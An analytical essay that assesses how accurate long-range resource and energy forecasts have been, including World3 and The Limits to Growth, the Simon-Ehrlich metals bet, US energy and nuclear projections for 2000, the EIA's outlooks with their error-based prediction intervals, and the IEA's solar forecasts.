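Resources are still finite. Rising reserves show that past estimates were too low, but not how much is left or what it will cost to extract. A forecaster who simply extended the growth of reserves would also be extrapolating without support.

### "Measurement without data"

Nordhaus first attacked the models in 1973, when he criticised *World Dynamics*, a 1971 book by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, whose earlier model was the basis for World3. Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), a defence of the models by the chemist Ugo Bardi, quotes his main charges. Nordhaus wrote that Forrester had taken none of the model's variables or relationships from real data. He also objected that, in the model, doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields would quadruple the output of pig iron.

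Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken single equations out of a system whose equations act together. For example, Nordhaus had compared one assumed link between living standards and birth rates with historical data in which other things were also changing. When Forrester ran the full model, its birth rates roughly matched the historical pattern. Bardi adds that the modellers did use real data to set the constants in their equations. In 1992 Nordhaus conceded that the World3 team seemed to have calibrated some equations.

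Forrester had a good answer to the point about birth rates, but the broader objection still holds. In the standard run, 95% of the resource stock remained in 1970. No data up to then could show how an economy behaves when half its resources are gone, yet the model's collapse depends on that behavior. The link between pollution and life expectancy was even less certain. Meadows and colleagues assumed that ten times the pollution of 1970 would have almost no effect on lifespans and that a hundred times would have a great effect. They argued that leaving pollution out would have been a bigger mistake, which may be right, but they openly called their assumption a best guess.

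### Were the runs predictions?

*The Limits to Growth* says its graphs are "not exact predictions" for any particular year. It compares the model to a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise and fall, but predicting when and where it will land takes much more information. The book leaves the vertical scales off the graphs to discourage readers from extracting numbers.

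Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article as saying the book predicted that the remaining 550 billion barrels of oil would run out by 1990. The book's table gives 455 billion barrels, and the 20-year lifetime is a conditional projection for known reserves. The book then points out that real availability depends on much more than the formula behind that projection. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, also corrects the belief that the book predicted a collapse before 2000.

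However, *The Limits to Growth* did forecast the general pattern. It said that unless the system changed in some major way, the growth of population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". It also said that most important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in 100 years. Both are claims about the world with a deadline of about 2072, and "certainly" expresses no doubt about the first. But the condition makes that forecast hard to prove wrong, because almost any century contains some major change.

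### What the later data can show

Several researchers have since compared World3's runs with what happened. Turner found that data for 1970–2000 matched the standard run well but matched runs with more technology or more stable policies poorly. Turner (2014) reached much the same conclusion in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, using about forty years of data.

Herrington (2021) repeated the comparison with the model's 2004 version in *Update to limits to growth*. The thesis behind that article, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), which Herrington wrote under the surname Branderhorst, compares four scenarios with data on ten variables and counts how often each scenario came closest, including ties.

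| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome in the model | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast innovation | Some decline, but no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology and new social priorities | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |

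The two best-fitting scenarios end very differently, but Branderhorst explains that they barely diverge before 2020, so the data can't be used to tell them apart, and warns that a few more years of data could change the ranking. For resources and pollution, which cause the two collapses, all four scenarios were still nearly identical. Early data on an S-curve can likewise fit curves that end very differently.

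Even where the scenarios fit the data well, they mostly match its levels. The thesis also compares rates of change, which should reveal an approaching turning point, and these often fit badly. According to every scenario, death rates should already have been rising, but they weren't. Food per person was higher than in any scenario, and its rate of change was far outside the range the thesis allowed for error.

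Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth* and used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series. Their measure of total error fell by 18%, from 0.332 to 0.272. The adjusted model still shows a collapse, caused by resource depletion, between 2024 and 2030. Pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run.

A better fit is not surprising with so many adjustable parameters, and some of the new values look odd. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The fit for human welfare, one of the better-measured variables, got worse. Nebel and colleagues treat the model as valid only while its curves are rising, because a collapse would change the social and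 economic relationships it represents. They also warn against relying on the timing of the peak. The recalibration therefore offers little support for a collapse by 2030, because that forecast depends on how the model behaves once the curves start to fall.

World3's agreement with the data does not favour its forecast of collapse over a simple extension of the trends of 1970, because both would have predicted more people, industry and pollution by 2000. The agreement does rule out some criticisms, such as the claim that the model bears no relation to the real world. It cannot confirm the collapse, because the years that would test it have only just begun. Defenders who say that the model was never meant to predict should also be careful about presenting a good match as a successful prediction.

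### Five metals and ten years

The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, was precise. Ehrlich, a biologist, had warned of imminent catastrophe in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and written that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Simon, an economist, thought that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to find more of a material or replace it. He invited Ehrlich to choose any raw material and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that the material's inflation-adjusted price would fall by then.

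Ehrlich, with help from John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet began on 29 September 1980 with an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each metal. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the real price of the basket had fallen by about 58%.

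Many people took Simon's win as proof that resource scarcity was not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested that conclusion by rerunning the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the 84 possible 25-year bets. The decade starting in 1980 was one of the 15 worst for his side, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was the best.

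Earlier reruns had favoured Simon. According to Kiel and colleagues, McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single century-long bet. Mark Perry found that he would have won again from 1990 to 2000. Both reruns used only a few of the possible starting years and left out the steep rise in metal prices after 2000. Simon could also win a century-long bet even if Ehrlich won many ten-year bets within it, because a few large price falls can outweigh many smaller rises.

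The 61.6% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bets that begin in 1950 and 1951, for example, share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods contain only about ten independent decades. If each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win at least six out of ten about 38% of the time. The reruns show that the starting date mattered a great deal, but not that metals generally become scarcer.

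### The value of one result

Metal prices also move for reasons largely unrelated to scarcity, including recessions, cartels, political upheaval and speculation. Suppose the chance of a price fall over ten years was 60% if Simon's theory was right and 40% if Ehrlich's was. Someone undecided between the two theories should be 60% confident in Simon's after seeing him win. Simon would need six more wins than losses, in independent decades, to raise the odds to about eleven to one. Using five metals helps only a little, because the same recession can lower all their prices at once.

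The result counts more heavily against a confident forecast of near-term scarcity. If one forecaster had given a 95% chance that the basket would become more expensive by 1990, and a rival had given a 60% chance that its price would fall, the outcome would multiply the odds in the rival's favor by twelve. Ehrlich had chosen the metals himself, so he could hardly blame the selection. But the size of the update depends on how confident he was, and he didn't have to state a probability to make the bet.

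The bet is much weaker evidence about *The Limits to Growth*, although people often cite it against the book. Branderhorst notes that none of the book's authors took part and that World3 doesn't model the prices of individual metals. In the authors' separate chromium model, the price stays low and constant for decades while better mining technology makes up for poorer ore, then rises steeply only near the end. Both Simon's view and that model would therefore predict a flat or falling price in the 1980s. A bet would have to run for much longer than ten years to tell them apart. Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on the terms of a rematch.

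## American forecasts of energy demand and nuclear power for the year 2000

While Meadows and colleagues were modelling the end of growth, most American energy planners expected growth to continue at its usual pace until at least 2000. Many of their forecasts ended in that year, which makes them easy to compare. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, examined long-range forecasts from 1950 to 1980, including dozens from a US Department of Energy review. Actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the review's range, lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible.

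Forecasts of nuclear power were much further off. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated civilian reactors, expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 2000, but the country had 98 GW that year.

### Why energy use grew so slowly

The table shows four of the forecasts that Craig and colleagues discuss, in exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is a million trillion joules.

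| Forecast | Basis | Predicted use in 2000 (EJ) | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Past trends and judgement | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | Growth of 3.6% a year | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree, 1975 | Higher prices and new policies | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Statistical model of the economy | 168 | 63% |
| *What happened* | | *103* | |

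Dupree and West wrote the last official forecast before the Arab oil embargo of 1973. They extended the previous two decades' growth rate of 3.6% a year to reach 201 EJ in 2000, which implies about 75 EJ in 1972. Actual growth from that level averaged only a little over 1% a year.

For decades, energy use had risen in step with the economy, and many forecasters treated this link as fixed. After the embargo, higher prices led companies and households to use energy more efficiently, and energy use no longer kept pace with economic growth. The economy also grew more slowly than forecasters had assumed.

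The oil embargo was hard to predict, but that explains only the errors in forecasts made before it. Dupree's revised figure from 1975 was still 67% too high. Hudson and Jorgenson, writing in the year of the second oil shock, got the prices for 2000 about right, at roughly $25 for a barrel of oil and 6 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but misjudged how people would respond to them. Later researchers found that models of this type give the correct total for 2000 only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. They attributed this to the models not allowing technology to improve in response to prices.

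The oldest forecast in the table was the best of the four, partly by luck. It was almost exactly right for 1980 because it was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s, and the errors cancelled out. Someone who scored it in 1980 would have trusted it too much, as many people did with Hubbert's forecast after 1970.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer, made a shape error that he could have caught with simple arithmetic. The share of American energy used to generate electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year, and Starr projected that it would reach about 50% in 2000. At that rate, it would have passed 100% around 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33%.

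Planners in California avoided this kind of mistake by counting appliances. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the California Energy Commission reasoned that this source of growth was almost exhausted and correctly predicted that electricity growth would slow. The commission identified this limit using data other than past electricity use, but its argument could still have failed if people had bought bigger houses or cooled them more.

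One forecaster, the physicist Amory Lovins, got total American energy use in 2000 almost exactly right. In the 1970s he described a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy, mainly to argue that it was possible. But energy use in his scenario was falling by 2000, whereas actual use grew by 1.7% a year in the 1990s. Lovins also expected no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country had. With dozens of forecasts, one low figure could be right by chance, so the total alone doesn't prove that Lovins understood the energy system better than other forecasters.

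Experts were poor at recognising a good forecast. In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the analysis in Lovins's study an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation and renewables gave it an A−.

Craig and colleagues add that a forecast can fail because people act on it. California's analysis, for example, influenced efficiency laws that reduced demand. High forecasts may have encouraged similar policies elsewhere, but nobody has measured how much of the error this explains. This is a weak defence of forecasts from the late 1970s, when forecasters could already see the new policies.

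### How 7% growth filled the order books

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, written by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that before the oil crisis, forecasters firmly believed electricity use in industrial countries would grow by 7–8% a year until at least the end of the century. Actual growth in the United States dropped to a few percent a year. Over 30 years, consumption would grow to 7.6 times its starting level at 7% a year, but only 2.4 times at 3%.

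Large power plants take years to plan and build, so utilities had to order them based on such forecasts. Suppose a utility that needs 100 units of capacity today orders plants for ten years ahead. If it expects demand to grow 7% a year, it plans for 197 units and orders 97. If demand grows only 3% a year, it needs 134 units, or 34 new ones. The forecast of total demand is then 46% too high, but the utility has ordered nearly three times as much new capacity as it needs.

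Utilities also had little reason to be cautious. Gielecki and Hewlett explain in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that state regulators virtually guaranteed that utilities could recover the cost of new plants through higher electricity prices. From 1965 to 1973 utilities ordered an average of 23 nuclear units a year, many of which they later cancelled. They placed their last order of the century in 1978, and by 1994 nobody had completed a reactor ordered after 1973.

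In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission counted 44 reactors with operating licences, 54 under construction and 109 on order, with a combined capacity of about 198 GW. In November 2003 the United States had 104 operating reactors with a combined capacity of 98 GW (Bodanski 2004, *Nuclear Power Development*). Slower growth in demand made many of the planned plants unnecessary, and rising costs made others unattractive.

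### Ranges that excluded the outcome

The AEC's 1972 range for nuclear capacity in 2000 was wide, with a top almost twice its bottom, but even the bottom was more than eight times the actual capacity. By December 1974, oil prices had quadrupled in the largest energy shock since the Second World War, yet the AEC had narrowed its range to 850–1,400 GW.

Slower electricity growth explains only part of the error. Over the 28 years from 1972 to 2000, assuming growth of 7% a year instead of 3% would make a forecast of total demand about 2.9 times too high. The AEC's forecast was between 8 and 15 times too high, so it must also have overestimated nuclear power's share of the total by a factor of roughly three to five. Because these errors multiply, two errors of about threefold, neither absurd alone, are enough to make a forecast nearly ten times too high.

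Goodman and Krymm list successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast made in 1962 was 40 GW, and later ones rose to 95 GW in 1966 and 150 GW in 1970 before falling to 102 GW in 1974. A 1960s article in the magazine Resources noted that the top of each Atomic Energy Commission forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next. Reactor orders kept exceeding the forecasts, so raising the forecasts seemed reasonable. But orders were only plans, and utilities placed them partly because they trusted forecasts of fast growth.

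The AEC also had an interest in high forecasts. Craig and colleagues say a forecast it made in 1962 was designed to sell nuclear plants by arguing that electricity demand would keep growing. But optimism about nuclear power extended beyond its promoters, since utilities risked large sums on it.

After the oil shock, the economic case for reactors looked even stronger. Goodman and Krymm estimated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil, and that the savings would repay a reactor's extra construction cost within three or four years. They recognised that finance, licensing and public opposition could slow construction, and that nobody could quantify several of these obstacles. They also warned that existing estimates of how demand responds to prices came from small price changes and were of little use after such a large one. Still, they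 expected nuclear power to provide close to 40% of the world's generating capacity by 2000. But the oil shock also reduced the growth in demand that would have justified new reactors.

### Three times too cheap

Farmer and Lafond cite threefold underestimates of nuclear costs that lasted for decades. One bad forecast can be bad luck, but an error that lasts this long means forecasters were not learning from finished plants.

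Until 1970, few plants had been finished, and analysts had complete cost figures for only about five reactors larger than 500 megawatts (MW). Manufacturers had sold several early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs, so analysts could learn little about construction costs from the prices utilities paid. By the time the first statistical analysis of reactor costs came out in 1974, utilities had ordered about 200 reactors.

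People still disagree about why costs rose. Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation, which is a plausible cause because Goodman and Krymm were already listing regulatory and legal difficulties in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed stricter safety rules after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, and Gielecki and Hewlett report that some of these required changes to equipment and plant layout. But costs were rising before the accident. Manufacturers lost money on their fixed-price plants in the 1960s, and *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* documents the rise with data that end in 1976.

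Size is another possible cause. The earliest American units averaged about 175 MW, while those planned in the late 1960s averaged nearly 900 MW. Companies expected larger reactors to produce cheaper electricity, but the planned plants were about five times as large as the ones they had run, so their cost estimates were extrapolations too.

A third explanation is the way companies built reactors. Goodman and Krymm mention constant design changes and construction problems. Builders assembled each plant largely on site, and if its design differed from the last one, they had less chance to improve through repetition. Factories that make millions of identical solar panels can repeat the same tasks every day and get better at them.

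These causes are hard to separate, because reactors became larger, rules stricter and designs more varied in the same years. They also reinforced one another through delay. At 10% interest, a five-year delay adds about 60% to the money already spent, whether a regulator, a design change or a builder's mistake caused it. The evidence therefore supports a combination of causes better than any single one, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

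A forecaster could have made a better forecast without settling that dispute. Once enough plants were finished, the forecaster could have compared their actual costs with the original estimates and seen that new estimates were probably too low as well.

### The official outlook since the 1980s

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The main projection, called the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary tax credits expire on schedule. It is therefore conditional on those assumptions, but companies and officials often use it as a forecast.

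EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares projections from past editions, mostly since 2005, with what happened. The agency generally overestimated total energy use, coal use, and the prices of coal and natural gas. It underestimated oil and gas production, wind power and solar power. Its projections of electricity prices and nuclear generation were fairly close. By then nuclear output depended mainly on existing plants, whose output is much easier to forecast than a construction boom.

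The assumption of unchanged laws explains some of these errors. The agency had to treat tax credits for wind and solar power as temporary, but Congress repeatedly extended them. New efficiency standards also reduced energy use. But the assumption doesn't explain why the agency missed the shale boom. In some years gas production exceeded even a special case that assumed abundant supplies and faster technical progress.

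Forecasts made closer to the target year were not always much more accurate. According to *Missing the Mark on Renewables* (Winters, 2021), the 2001 edition projected that renewables would supply 8.1% of American electricity in 2020, and the 2005 edition projected 8.5%. The 2015 edition, only five years ahead, projected 15.6%. The actual share was 19.7%.

*Nobody knows the future of energy* (Dessler, 2026) plots the agency's projections since 2008 for each source of electricity against the outcomes. In 2008 the agency expected coal generation to grow. Coal generation began to fall almost immediately, but the agency did not project a long-term decline until 2023. It underestimated gas for years, and its projections for wind and solar before 2015 were very poor. Its projections for coal and gas combined were better because gas was replacing coal, so the overestimates for coal partly cancelled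 out the underestimates for gas.

The projections made in 2023 and 2025 also differ sharply from those made in 2026. Dessler attributes this to politics, since the earlier projections assumed the clean-energy subsidies of President Biden's Inflation Reduction Act and the 2026 ones assume their reversal. A model of fuel costs cannot predict such a policy change, because it depends on who wins elections.

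Dessler argues that forecasters usually overestimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. This holds for wind and solar power, but nuclear power is a large exception. A test of the agency's record also shows that the direction of past errors is an unreliable guide to future errors.

### Building intervals from past errors

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, used the agency's past errors to estimate how wrong its next projection might be. They collected projections of 18 quantities from the outlooks published between 1982 and 2016, and grouped the errors by how many years ahead each projection was made. For each group, they calculated the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the errors, and placed a bell curve of that width around a new projection. This method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

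For most quantities, the error is the forecast divided by the outcome, minus 1. For prices, Kaack and colleagues used the natural logarithm of that ratio, because a price can triple but can't fall by 200%. The table gives 90% prediction intervals for a forecast of 100, calculated from their standard deviations.

| Quantity | Interval 5 years ahead | Interval 10 years ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electricity sales | 93–108 | 88–115 |
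| Total energy use | 92–109 | 86–119 |
| Oil production | 82–129 | 81–131 |
| Coal use | 83–125 | 76–145 |
| Natural gas price | 37–272 | 27–369 |
| Oil price | 39–258 | 20–489 |

A ten-year forecast of electricity sales is fairly informative, but when a ten-year forecast puts oil at $80 a barrel, the actual price could be anywhere from about $16 to $390.

To test the method, Kaack and colleagues built intervals using data up to 2002 and checked them against later outcomes. They also compared the intervals with the agency's scenarios, which show the effects of different assumptions about growth, prices and technology. On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenario, so a reader who treated the scenarios as a range of likely outcomes would usually have been wrong. The agency never claimed that its scenarios covered a particular share of possible futures.

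Bell curves based on past errors did better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities. The score used to compare them rewards putting probability close to the outcome and penalises needlessly wide ranges, so the bell curves did not do better simply by being wide.

Kaack and colleagues also tried correcting each projection for its past bias. If the agency had usually been 5% too high, for example, they lowered the new projection by about that much. This made the forecasts worse for 16 of the 18 quantities, so the size of past errors was more useful than their direction, which mostly didn't help. Nuclear construction costs, which forecasters underestimated for decades, seem to have been an unusual case in which a correction would have helped.

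Simple forecasts did surprisingly well. A no-change forecast, which assumes that a quantity will stay at its latest value, was more accurate than the agency's projection for 10 of the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues caution that their test period favoured the no-change forecast because several long trends had recently broken. Craig and colleagues cite a similar result for utilities between 1972 and 1982, when complex statistical models did no better than judgement and the extension of past trends.

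A more serious limitation is that the method reflects only past surprises, and the outlooks in the sample began after the major break of the 1970s. For total energy use, the standard deviation is about 11% at 12 years. Even if it kept growing in proportion to time, it would be only about 25% at 28 years. The 1972 forecast of energy use in 2000 was 95% too high, an error nearly four times as large. If errors followed a bell curve, one that large would have a chance of roughly one in 10,000. Kaack and colleagues acknowledge that extreme errors are common in energy forecasting and that a bell curve may understate them. Their intervals are best read as minimum widths for periods without a major break.

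The trend in American electricity demand has since changed again. *Soaring U.S. electricity demand boosts gas-fired generation and revives coal-fired plants* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that demand grew by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019 but has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 2020, partly because of data centres. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (November 2026) estimated that generation would rise by 2.7% in 2026 and forecast a further 1.2% rise in 2027. If a forecast had extended the flat trend for ten years and demand had instead grown by 1.7% a year, demand would have ended up about 17% above the forecast, just outside the 90% interval in the table.

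## The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts

The EIA covers the United States, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) covers the whole world in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA's solar projections are probably the best-known case of a forecaster repeating the same mistake. In 2015 the agency projected that, under the policies of the time, the world would have 1,405 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2050. The world already had 1,610 GW by 2023, according to *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024).

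### One steep line and many flat ones

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the pattern famous with a chart that compares the solar capacity added each year with the agency's projections. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) describes a version based on 13 of the previous 16 years' outlooks. The line for actual additions climbs steeply, while each projection starts near that line and then runs almost level. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) notes that every projection since 2002 had been wrong, nearly always from its first year.

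According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point to the latest figures every year, then forecast that additions would stay at about that level. This corrected the level but repeated the error in the growth rate. If additions grow by 30% a year and a forecaster holds them flat, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 3.7 after five and 14 after ten. Updating the starting point removes the accumulated error, but it starts building up again at once.

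Business Insider describes an International Energy Agency projection from around 2016 in which developers would add about 50 GW of solar capacity a year, with a decline starting in 2017. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) cites agency figures showing that they added 634 GW in 2025, nearly 13 times as much. Later editions of the forecast started higher but were also too low.

| Edition | Scenario | Projection | What happened |
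|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | New policies | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2018 | New policies | Additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW added in 2025 |
| 2022 | Net zero emissions by 2050 | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 634 GW added in 2025 |

The 2018 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The 2022 figure comes from a review of every outlook the agency published between 1993 and 2022, which Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland summarise in a pv magazine column. They found that the agency had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but had greatly underestimated solar power. Breyer has long criticised the agency, but Pielke reads the review's data independently in *Hits and Misses* and agrees on both points.

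Total demand was easier to forecast. It rose almost in a straight line, apart from dips in the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, and for most of the period solar power was too small to affect it. The agency could therefore be right about the total while being badly wrong about its fastest-growing part. It also corrected its coal forecasts much faster than its solar forecasts. Pielke notes that the outlooks of 2006–2008 projected a massive increase in coal power, and that by 2010 the agency had cut that projection substantially.

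### Why the lines were flat

Critics have suggested that the agency used outdated costs, built limits on growth into its model, ignored policies that governments had not yet adopted, or was afraid of looking extreme. Any of these would make solar projections too low, but their other effects would differ.

The agency's cost assumptions do seem to have lagged behind actual costs. In 2016 Breyer told Evans, for *How have the IEA’s renewable forecasts changed?* (2016), that the agency's construction costs were 20–30% too high. Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst, told him that he expected the cost of solar systems to fall by 5–10% a year, where the agency assumed 4%. The 2020 outlook is a partial test of how much these assumptions mattered, because the agency revised its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, and its projections rose a lot. But *‘Exceptional new normal’*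 (Evans, 2021) reports that within six months the agency raised its forecast of wind and solar growth in 2021 by another 25%, so better cost figures helped but didn't stop the forecasts from being too low. High cost assumptions also don't easily explain why growth should stop as soon as the projection begins.

Missing policies were probably not the main cause of the error, because it also appears in scenarios that assume strong policies. Pielke shows that solar additions were far too low even in the scenarios that start from a climate goal and work backwards. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, and the world came close to that 15 years early without adopting the scenario's policies. The 2021 revision also suggests this, since its largest part was for China, where more projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies. Policy did matter in the United States,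 where the agency raised its forecast by more than 20% because it expected Congress to extend tax credits.

Koomey thinks the agency treated policy as the main driver of solar power, perhaps the only one. In the 2017 outlook, assuming that governments would renew expiring policies nearly doubled the forecast for yearly installations by 2040. This view leads to a contradiction, because if policies had produced exponential growth for a decade, keeping them should have produced more growth. Panel costs had also fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so even flat additions of 100 GW a year would have kept making panels cheaper, which should have attracted more buyers.

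Limits built into the model would best explain the flat lines. Koomey suspects that the model capped solar and wind power to reflect the difficulty of running a grid on variable sources. The evidence is circumstantial, because Hoekstra says the agency would not let outsiders see how the model worked. But around 2000, Koomey and colleagues had found three layers of such limits in the EIA's model, and these limits held back wind power even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. It is still unclear why a limit meant for grids with a lot of solar power would take effect in the first year of a projection, when most grids had very little.

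Fear of looking extreme is the hardest explanation to test. A timid forecaster would revise too little each time and so keep revising in the same direction, as the agency did, but any uncorrected flaw in a model would produce the same pattern. The coal projections of 2006–2008 were extreme, which is evidence against general timidity. Most plausibly, the model assumed that only new policies or looser limits could produce solar growth, and outdated costs made the error larger.

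### Does "not a forecast" excuse the errors?

The agency's standard reply is that its scenarios are conditional projections. IEA's *Context and scenario design*, part of the 2025 outlook, repeats that "None of the scenarios are forecasts." According to Hoekstra, the agency's position was that it had worked out what would happen without new policies, and that reading this as a prediction was the reader's mistake.

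This defence has some merit. A conditional projection can miss in the same direction for years without being wrong, if its condition keeps failing in that direction. Governments did keep adding support for solar power, just as Congress kept extending the tax credits that the EIA had to treat as temporary, so one-sided errors alone don't refute the defence. But it explains the whole gap only if governments introduced large unplanned subsidies almost every year, and Hoekstra objects that they often didn't.

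The agency's five-year reports on renewable energy are stronger evidence, because it does call those forecasts. Evans compared the editions from 2013 to 2016 and found that their forecasts were flat too. In 2015 the world added a record 153 GW of capacity across all renewable sources. The 2016 edition, which the agency advertised as a significant upward revision, forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Its forecast for 2016–2021 averaged about 138 GW a year. An "accelerated case", which the agency had introduced in 2015 in case its main forecast was too low, averaged about 177 GW a year. In 2020 developers added 280 GW.

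The agency has since accepted part of the critics' argument. When it revived the Current Policies Scenario in 2025, it warned against calling the scenario business as usual. In a passage that Evans quotes, it explained that where new technologies are already spreading for sound economic reasons, business as usual would mean that change continues and sometimes accelerates. By that reasoning, keeping policies fixed never implied that additions would stay flat. The defence excuses some of the error in the long-range outlooks, but not the five-year forecasts or the flat lines.

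### Higher forecasts and a falling market

After 2020 the agency raised its forecasts quickly. In May 2021 its forecast for wind and solar power exceeded even the accelerated case it had published the previous November as an upper estimate to allow for error. Carbon Brief calculated in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* that the 2022 edition of the agency's five-year report forecast 28% more renewable growth than it had a year earlier, and 76% more than two years earlier, for the same five-year period.

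By 2024 the agency expected more than 16,000 GW of solar capacity in 2050, more than 11 times its figure from 2015. But the shape of the forecast had changed much less than its level. Growing from 1,610 GW in 2023 to 16,000 GW in 2050 requires average net additions of about 530 GW a year, close to what developers installed in 2024. The 2025 outlook's Current Policies Scenario also held additions at about the 2024 level, averaging 540 GW a year until 2035, mainly because fitting more solar power into grids is difficult, according to pv magazine. The average in the Stated Policies Scenario was 650 GW a year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

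Then the market stopped growing. Solar additions had still risen by about 12% in 2025, partly because Chinese developers rushed to finish projects before competitive auctions replaced fixed prices. They installed nearly 370 GW that year, according to Kowatek's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*, in PV Tech. In the first nine months of 2026, Chinese additions fell by almost 55% from a year earlier, according to Kizhakedath's *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (2026).

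For 2026 as a whole, the agency expects 547 GW of solar additions worldwide, down 14% and the first fall in more than a decade. The consultancy GlobalData also expects a fall but dates the previous one to 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). The agency and the research firm BloombergNEF mainly blame the Chinese pricing reform. In Folha de S.Paulo's *Mundo gerará menos energia renovável pela primeira vez em cinco anos* (2026), the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, which expects a fall in renewable additions overall, instead cited inadequate grids and trade barriers.

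Other forecasts were now too high. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF's August forecast for the year was 649 GW, which it cut to 556 GW on 30 November, its third cut of the year. If the new figure is right, the August forecast was 17% too high with only four months of the year left.

The Current Policies Scenario's 540 GW is very close to the expected 547 GW, but it is an average until 2035, so one year can't confirm it. Grid problems, the reason given for the figure, did play some part. BloombergNEF says that several large markets are becoming saturated and that operators must switch solar plants off for more hours. Still, a forecaster who predicts the end of growth every year deserves little credit for being right in the year it ends. Evans noted in 2016 that an S-curve might one day make the flat forecasts come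 true.

The International Energy Agency and BloombergNEF both expect growth in annual solar additions to resume in 2027, but slowly. For 2030, the agency forecasts 632 GW of additions and BloombergNEF forecasts 658 GW, both close to the 2025 level. The agency forecasts 3,600 GW of additions in total for 2026–2031, an average of 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). It also expects China to exceed its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity by almost 30%, so it no longer treats official plans as an upper limit.

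### How a plain exponential would have scored

Solar capacity in 2023 was 40 times its 2010 level, which implies about 40 GW in 2010 and average growth of 33% a year. A reader commenting on pv magazine USA's 2020 article put capacity at 583 GW and predicted that it would double to 1,200 GW by 2025. That required additions of only about 100 GW a year, the level of the late 2010s. Taking 583 GW as the figure for the end of 2019, we can compare flat additions with exponential growth, though the results are approximate because the sources count capacity in slightly different ways.

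| Method, using data up to 2019 | Capacity in 2025 (GW) | Error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Additions stay at 100 GW a year | 1,180 | 58% too low |
| Capacity keeps growing at its 2010–2019 rate (35% a year) | 3,460 | 24% too high |
| *What happened* | *2,800* | |

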